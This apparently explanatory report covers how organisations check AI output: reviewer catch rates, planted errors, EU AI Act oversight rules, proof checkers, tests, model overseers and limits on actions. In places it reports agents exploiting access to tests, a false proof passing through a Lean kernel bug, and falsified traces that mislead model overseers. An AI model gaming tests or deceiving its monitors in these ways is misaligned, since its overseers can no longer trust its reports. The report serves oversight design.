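Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The survey included 86 systems in regular use or in a pilot, but respondents could skip questions, so the percentages here come from smaller groups. Of 60 systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Of 31 systems, 74% relied on people to check whether outputs were correct, and 52% used a language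 model as a judge, often alongside people.

Every team in the interviews that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. Two teams had the model score its confidence in each response, sent the low-scoring ones to experts and drew a random sample of the rest. One of these teams automates clinicians' requests for insurance approval, where the consequences of a mistake, such as delayed treatment, may take a long time to appear.

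Many teams also restricted what an agent could do. One agent investigates faults in a live computer system but can only read data and write a report, which an engineer then acts on. Other teams first released their agents to employees, who could spot errors more easily than customers could and were harmed less by them.

The survey describes common practice but did not measure how many errors the reviewers caught. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks. Agents have also become much more autonomous since 2025, so the limit of ten steps may already be less common.

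### When a second reviewer helps

If two clerks each catch 40% of errors independently, the probability that both miss an error is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Together they would catch 64%, leaving 180 of the 500 errors instead of the 300 left by one clerk. In practice, clerks with the same training tend to miss the same errors, so the pair would probably catch less than 64%.

Suppose half of the errors are obvious, such as sending a parking complaint to Housing, and each clerk catches 75% of them. The other half are subtle, such as overlooking a second problem raised in a letter's last line, and each clerk catches 5% of those. Each clerk still catches 40% overall. Together they catch about 94% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones, or 52% overall. They miss 241 errors, 226 of them subtle. Adding the second clerk doubles the council's reading time and catches 59 more errors. If either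 clerk can reject a letter, false rejections may nearly double too.

A second reviewer with different strengths is far more useful. If the second clerk caught 5% of the obvious errors and 75% of the subtle ones, the pair would catch 76% of each kind and leave only 119 errors, although neither clerk is better than before. Reviewers rarely complement each other so perfectly, but the council can get closer by giving them different jobs. One could read the letter without seeing the system's choice, while the other checks the chosen department against its list of duties. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict, because it could sway them just as the machine's suggestion does.

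### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors and counting how many they find. The errors they report in ordinary work aren't enough to calculate the rate, because the organisation doesn't know how many they missed. Programmers have planted errors in this way, a method known as error seeding, since the 1970s. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapons.

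For the council, the procedure would be:

1. Collect real errors from earlier tests of the system, including subtle ones. If there are too few, make more by changing correct outputs, for instance by deleting an important fact from a summary.
2. Mix them into the clerks' ordinary work, about ten a week among 1,000 letters, without marking them. Staff should know that the council plants errors, but not when.
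3. Record which ones the clerks catch, separately for each kind of error.
4. Correct every planted error before anyone acts on it, and tell the clerk what they missed.
5. To measure false rejections, have two people confirm that a sample of outputs is correct, and count how many of these the clerks reject.

After ten weeks, the council will have planted 100 errors. If the clerks catch 40 of them, their true catch rate probably lies between 31% and 50%. With 30 planted errors and 12 caught, the range would be about 25% to 58%, which is too wide for most decisions.

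The council can then estimate how many real errors remain. If the clerks caught 200 real errors and their catch rate is 40%, there were about 200/0.4 = 500 errors, of which about 300 remain. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number remaining could be from 200 to about 445.

This estimate will make the clerks look better than they are if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones. Planting also makes errors more common, and people tend to catch a larger share of them when they are common. Adding 100 errors to the old model's 500 makes little difference, but it would double the number in the better model's output. The council would then be measuring clerks who are more alert than they would normally be. It could, however, keep planting errors permanently to keep the clerks alert.

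The council can also estimate the number of errors without planting any, by having two clerks independently check the same letters. Suppose 1,000 letters contain 50 errors. If each clerk finds 20 and eight of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20/8 = 50. This works only if the clerks' misses are independent. With the obvious and subtle errors described above, both clerks would find about 14 of the same errors, and the estimate would be 20 × 20/14, or about 29. Because the method underestimates the system's errors when clerks tend to miss the same ones, the council should treat the result as a minimum.

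### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the system's answer is one of the better-supported remedies. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. They followed wrong advice significantly less often than those who received the advice with an explanation, though they still followed some of it. Participants liked the more effective designs least, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most.

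The main drawback is the time required, since a clerk who first decides where every letter should go is doing the whole job again. For summaries, it may be enough for an officer to skim the file and write down the three most important facts before opening the draft. That would help reveal omissions, which are hard to notice once a fluent summary has shaped the officer's view of what is important. The council could also limit this procedure to eviction cases and the random sample.

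Explanations have a weaker record. They did not help programmers overall in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together. They seem to help when they make an answer quicker to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking easy. A link to the exact paragraph of a housing file is therefore likely to help an officer more than a page of reasoning about why the draft is right.

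Warnings about individual outputs raised physicians' diagnostic scores by 7.6 points in the later trial by Qazi and colleagues. Such warnings take reviewers little time but depend on a signal that distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones. A notice under every answer that the system can make mistakes gives a reviewer no reason to check one answer more carefully than another.

Training alone has not been enough. In the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice misled physicians who had all taken a course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Practice with feedback looks more promising. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, it roughly doubled how often people overrode wrong answers when combined with payment. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep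 finding targets later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. The council could provide such practice during normal work by planting errors.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers to protect their attention, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skill in the underlying work. They also want developers to add deliberate friction, such as a pause before an important decision. They do not report how much any of these measures would improve the catch rate. Rotation has long been used in aviation, where EU rules normally limit staff who screen cabin baggage to 20 minutes of continuous viewing. Reviewers can also rotate into doing the work without the system. If housing officers write one decision in ten themselves, the council gives up about a tenth of the time the system saves, but the officers keep practising and the council gets fresh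 cases for testing the system.

### Auditing what reviewers understand

A reviewer may approve work without understanding it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a test of understanding for companies that develop the most advanced AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they have to explain the design, the results and the ways it could fail, without help from AI. Each important part must be understood by at least one of them. If they fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they can show they understand it.

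Random audits detect a widespread problem fairly quickly. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. The meetings alone for 17 audits would take each side about 25 hours, and the auditors also have to study the work beforehand.

Nobody has piloted these audits, so their effect has not been measured. Bodkin and colleagues expect the audits to make people check more carefully, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. Giving short notice of an audit should make it harder to cram for. Auditors could come under pressure if the company pays them, so the proposal includes an independent board to oversee them.

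A council could use a much smaller version in which an officer explains, from the file and without the system, why an applicant qualified for housing. This would expose an officer who approves drafts without reading them. The council would still need planted errors, because an officer who understands a decision in general can overlook a wrong date in it.

### When output grows faster than the reviewers' time

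A clerk with ten hours a week can read 600 letters at one minute each. That is 60% of the letters if the council receives 1,000 a week, and 30% if it receives 2,000. The clerk could instead read all 2,000 by spending 18 seconds on each, and the council's records would still show that a person had approved every letter.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time output per developer had roughly doubled.

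By then, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of changes more than tripled, the number that received a written human comment still rose by about two thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra changes were approved quickly or left to machines.

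The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These results are a serious argument against requiring human review of everything. The reviews that disappeared may have caught few important errors, or the automated reviewers may have caught such errors instead. But counting reversals misses security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain, and He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. They studied a single company with generous AI budgets, where developers chose when to adopt the tools.

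AI-written code does not seem to need less review per change. At the company, it took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, but He and colleagues found no such increase.

Open-source projects show a similar strain. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations and found that regular contributors submitted far more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. The median increase was 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. Comments may have become less frequent because the code contained fewer problems, or because the same people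 had more to read.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. For the council, this means calculating review time before it expands the system. If every eviction letter needs ten minutes and the officers have 20 hours a week, they can review at most 120 letters a week. Any more would have to wait or go out with less checking than the council had decided they needed.

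### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that authorities use to decide who qualifies for public benefits, but probably not a simple letter sorter. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

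- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. Separate confirmation is sensible, but both people may still be fooled by the same resemblance. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

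None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

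Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but will find it much harder to establish whether people will press it at the right moment. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act focuses too much on the provider and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a provider can warn a council about the bias, but cannot give the council's clerks more than 18 seconds per letter.

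### Whether mandatory oversight legitimises faulty systems

Ben Green made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight then does harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the output, even though that official had little chance of noticing the error.

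Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could review both before the agency adopted the system. This would move the burden of proof from the clerk at the end of the process to the agency.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it combines oversight with requirements for accuracy, robustness and risk management, and that Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that persist despite the other rules. A person who can override a system can also deal with cases nobody anticipated and hear appeals from people who have been refused housing. Even if reviewers catch only 200 of 500 errors, they spare 200 residents some trouble.

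These replies justify involving a person, but they don't answer Green's point about false assurance. If a council accepts a system with a 5% error rate only because a clerk will check the output, and the checks reduce the rate to 3%, residents still face errors from a system the council would otherwise have rejected. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many errors the clerks made when they did the work themselves.

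Green's objection is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present, and much weaker where an organisation plants errors to test its reviewers, calculates the error rate that remains after review and refuses to use the system if that rate is too high. Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system could support such a test, but the article does not specify one, and a provider could try to comply with good documentation and a stop button.

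## Checks that do not depend on a human reader

Without a human reader, a computer can verify a mathematical proof or run a program's tests, another model can review the system's work, and ordinary software can block actions that might do too much damage. These checks can keep up with a system that produces far more than people can read, but each covers only certain kinds of error.

### Proofs that a computer can check

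A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms or from results it has already accepted. The author has to write both the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Suppose one step replaces a − (b − c) with a − b − c. A tired reader may overlook the wrong sign, but the checker rejects the proof because no rule of arithmetic allows that step.

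In Lean, a small part of the program called the kernel checks each step of a proof, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The proof's author doesn't need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects a wrong step no matter who wrote it. Even a model that finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts is useful, since the kernel rejects the other 99.

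On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need more than 23 years of full-time work to finish it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker finished checking it in under 28 minutes.

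The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it 16 months before the proof appeared.
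2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The checkers ran on an exported copy that contained no working code, in case the original included something that could tamper with them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious.

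Proof checkers can also have bugs that let false proofs pass. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. The proof was false, but it passed by exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers released a fix an hour after they received a report of the bug, according to their account, quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a second checker lacked this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. Running several checkers therefore greatly reduces the chance that a false proof will pass, but does not eliminate it. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem.

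### Whether the statement is the right one

A proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that for natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

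That mistake would be discovered, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. "Every eviction letter dated 31 February goes to Housing" is true of any letter sorter, even one that sends everything to Parks, because no letter has that date. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) warns of this risk when models write the statements as well as the proofs. Its method keeps the main promises about the software fixed and lets the model write only the intermediate statements.

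The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had examined the formal statement long before anyone had a proof. Other statements take more work to check. According to Xena, the formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. Reading 5,600 lines is feasible, but it still relies on human reviewers, who can miss errors in definitions as they do in other text.

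When only some results have formal proofs, errors can remain in the work that is released. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and it withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and two others depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

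About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three it withdrew did. A complete formal proof would have exposed the sign error before publication. The company had warned that unverified results might contain errors, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

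Some papers came with Lean code that did not verify their main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always verified the main result.

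### What verified software guarantees

Proof checkers also work on software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

The work started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. There are about 10²⁴ inputs of ten bytes, and trying them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years. A proof covers all of them at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that 239 test programs built from the libraries cannot crash, misuse memory or fail an internal check on any input under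 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, and Rocq, a separate proof checker, confirmed the proofs.

The work exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired some of the bugs and then proved the properties of the repaired code, so those proofs do not cover the versions people were already using.

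The guarantees are also narrow. They cover programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for one type of processor and running in a mathematical model of Linux. They don't rule out other kinds of bugs. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy the same property, because it would never crash.

Google DeepMind's agents wrote millions of lines in the proof language Lean to show that the compiled encryption library in the messaging app Signal does what its specification requires, and they flagged 1% of the code for people to review. The researchers spent most of their effort on the specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes their conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". According to the article, such a proof probably wouldn't catch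 malicious code elsewhere in the app that copied users' messages.

A proof may also describe a design that differs from the program people run. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. A council could use something like it to confirm that its supplier had not replaced the model the council tested. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. Producing the evidence also takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as generating an ordinary reply, and the certified reply may still be false.

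Ordinary software can check parts of a council's work, although little of that work can be stated as a theorem. If a general-purpose system reads a tenant's payslips, a conventional program can apply the benefit formula, which prevents arithmetic errors but not misreadings of the payslips. A program can also confirm that every quotation in a summary appears word for word in the housing file. This easily catches invented quotations, but not omissions.

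### Tests that check what their authors thought of

Most software has tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expects. Suppose a council accepts appeals through day 14, and an agent writes a program that accepts them only before day 14. Tests for day 5 and day 30 will pass, and only a test for day 14 will fail. If the agent also writes the tests, it may repeat its misreading of the rule in them, and then even the test for day 14 will pass.

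Errors of this kind survive in published software too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow without necessarily crashing or giving any other sign that an automated tool would notice. The researchers took 21 such bugs that developers had already found in four widely used projects, including the database SQLite. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty code and counted a bug as found only if the model produced an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. In half of the trials, they also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results:

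| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when the model was told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to argue informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzz tests written with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyses many possible inputs at once | 0 | 2 confirmed |

Fuzz tests did badly because they mostly detect crashes. A test can detect a wrong result only if it includes the right one or a rule that the result must satisfy.

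The second column is too optimistic for everyday use, because the researchers knew which rule the code had broken, and a program's owner does not. The models may also have remembered some of the bugs. Without seeing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the newer Mythos 5.2 found five by reviewing the code.

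Even so, the difference between the columns suggests that stating testable rules is a good use of an expert's time. A housing officer who can't read code can state that day 14 counts, that a refund never exceeds the original payment and that no household appears on the waiting list twice. A programmer or a model can turn each rule into a test that runs after every change. However, Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

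The agent should not be able to edit the tests or read their expected answers, since METR has caught agents exploiting this access. Even hidden tests can be incomplete. Rein's results showed that code can pass its tests and still be unfit for use. People may also reject working code for reasons that are hard to test, such as the code being difficult to maintain.

### Models that check other models

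A second model can read large numbers of summaries or agents' records and decide whether to accept each one. It can accept bad work or reject good work, and the way the first model's work is presented can affect its decisions.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, tested five models as overseers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one, in which case the overseer always had a customer review that showed the problem. Every overseer judged every recommendation with no account of how the assistant had chosen it, with a short summary, with a detailed list of checks and with a more elaborate version of that list. When the recommendation was wrong, the most elaborate version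 falsely claimed that the assistant had verified the requirement that the restaurant failed. The study also varied whether the reviews had labels showing which restaurant they described.

A false claim of this kind did not stop the overseers from catching errors. Across 4,551 judgments, they caught 99% to 100% of them, whatever account they saw. But longer accounts made them reject more correct work. When the reviews had no labels, false rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. For Qwen3-Next-80B, they rose from 58% to 96% with the most elaborate account, and its confidence was about as high in wrong rejections as in correct acceptances.

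About 60% of the false rejections happened because the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews removed this problem, but Qwen still rejected 65% of the correct recommendations that came with the most elaborate account. The two Claude models changed much less, so a buyer has to measure false rejections for the model it plans to use.

At these rates, an overseer would catch nearly every error but also flag many correctly routed letters. Suppose the council's system routes 10,000 letters and misroutes 500. At the rates for unlabelled evidence and no account, the overseer would flag about 493 of the errors and 3,705 correctly routed letters. With a detailed account, it would flag all 500 errors and 5,700 correctly routed letters. A clerk who must read every flagged letter would then read 6,200 instead of about 4,200.

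The near-perfect catch rate applies to errors that one visible review contradicts. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested models on a harder task, deciding whether short pieces of C and C++ code contained a security flaw. The models also received notes from a code-analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. Some false notes stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing.

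Across 16,572 audits, notes that wrongly said the code was protected lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that wrongly said a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points.

The code auditors often accepted false assurances, while the restaurant overseers rejected them, perhaps because the code was harder to check. A review that complains about an $80 meal directly contradicts a claim of low prices, but an auditor has to work through the code to learn whether a safety check protects every route to a risky operation.

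Telling the auditors to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction worked on the first set of code but failed on new code. It worked better to have the model check each note in a separate step and then show it which notes were wrong. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model and by half as much for a second, though the second gain could have been due to chance. A council that uses a model to check an agent's work should likewise have the model compare each claim that a check was completed with the tool's actual output before it judges the work as a whole.

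False alarms from models can create extra work for people. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports of possible security flaws from an Anthropic project. He examined 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic said the bottleneck was its capacity to check such findings by hand. A report is much quicker to check if it includes an input that makes the program visibly fail, because a computer can run the program on that input.

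### Errors that two models share

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each misroute 5% of the council's 10,000 letters, and clerks read every letter that the models route differently. If the errors are independent, the second model will misroute about 25 of the 500 letters that the first gets wrong. If it picks at random among the four wrong departments, it will choose the same one as the first model for about six of those 25. The clerks would therefore see about 494 of the first model's 500 errors.

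Now suppose that half of each model's errors are on letters that mislead both models in the same way, such as complaints about a noisy park that are really about a neighbour. The models agree on the wrong department for those 250 letters, so no clerk checks them. A third model with the same weakness would agree too, which would make the wrong answer look even more reliable.

Different models may share weaknesses because developers train them with similar methods and on much of the same public text, and some facts are missing from all of it. Liu and Gao found that models from four companies all tended to trust false assurances, though to varying degrees. They did not measure how often two models make the same error on the same case, which a buyer needs to know.

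The council can measure how often two models misroute the same letters by testing both on its own labelled letters. If each model misroutes 50 letters out of 1,000, independent errors would overlap on only two or three letters. An overlap of 25 would show that the second model can catch at most about half of the first one's errors. The council should repeat the count when either supplier changes its model, and should not assume that different brand names mean different underlying models.

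Proof checkers largely avoid this problem because they apply fixed rules and do not share a language model's statistical tendency to write plausible but invalid steps. Tests and database look-ups have the same advantage, so they usually add more to a model's own review than a second opinion from a similar model does.

### Limits on what the system can do

The remaining safeguards restrict the system's outputs or actions, so they work even on errors no one has noticed. Ordinary software has to enforce them, because an agent can fail to follow a written instruction.

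The simplest restriction is a fixed list of outputs, which stops both general-purpose and narrow systems from inventing a department. With this restriction, the council's system can no longer draft a reply or explain that a letter raises two problems, though the council can recover some of this by adding "a person should read this" as a sixth option. The system can still choose the wrong option from the list. In the restaurant experiment, the overseers gave a usable decision to accept or reject in 99.8% of cases, but many of those decisions were wrong.

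Narrow permissions limit what an agent can see and change. An agent that can read one tenant's file but cannot send email or open other files cannot leak the whole archive. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes Anthropic's argument for a similar approach in software, that removing unnecessary access to code reduces the risk from all of its unknown flaws at once. However, a restricted agent can't finish jobs that need the missing access, such as comparing a tenant's case with similar ones. It can still write a misleading report about the file it is allowed to read, and an officer may act on that report.

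Limits on spending and deletion set a maximum loss. Suppose a council's agent may refund parking charges up to £100 each and £2,000 a day. If a fault makes it approve every request, the council loses at most £2,000 that day. Staff have to handle larger refunds, and on a busy day the limit will also block valid small ones. The council needs a limit per customer too, or the agent could split a £250 refund into three smaller ones. Even with all these limits, the agent could still make forty wrong refunds of £50 to different customers in a day.

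Similarly, if an agent misunderstood a request to tidy a database, a limit of 20 deleted records an hour would contain most of the damage, provided it also blocked any single command that deletes a whole table. But a legitimate clean-up of 10,000 old records would take nearly three weeks unless a person raised the limit.

Making actions reversible gives people time to discover an error. The council's software could keep deleted files in a folder for 30 days and hold outgoing emails for an hour. This uses more storage and slows the system, and it works only if somebody notices the error in time. A wrong date in a housing file may go unnoticed for years. Some actions, such as sending a tenant's medical details to a stranger, cannot be undone. The council can let an agent move letters between folders without asking, but it should require a person's approval for irreversible actions and allow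 only as many as its officers have time to review.
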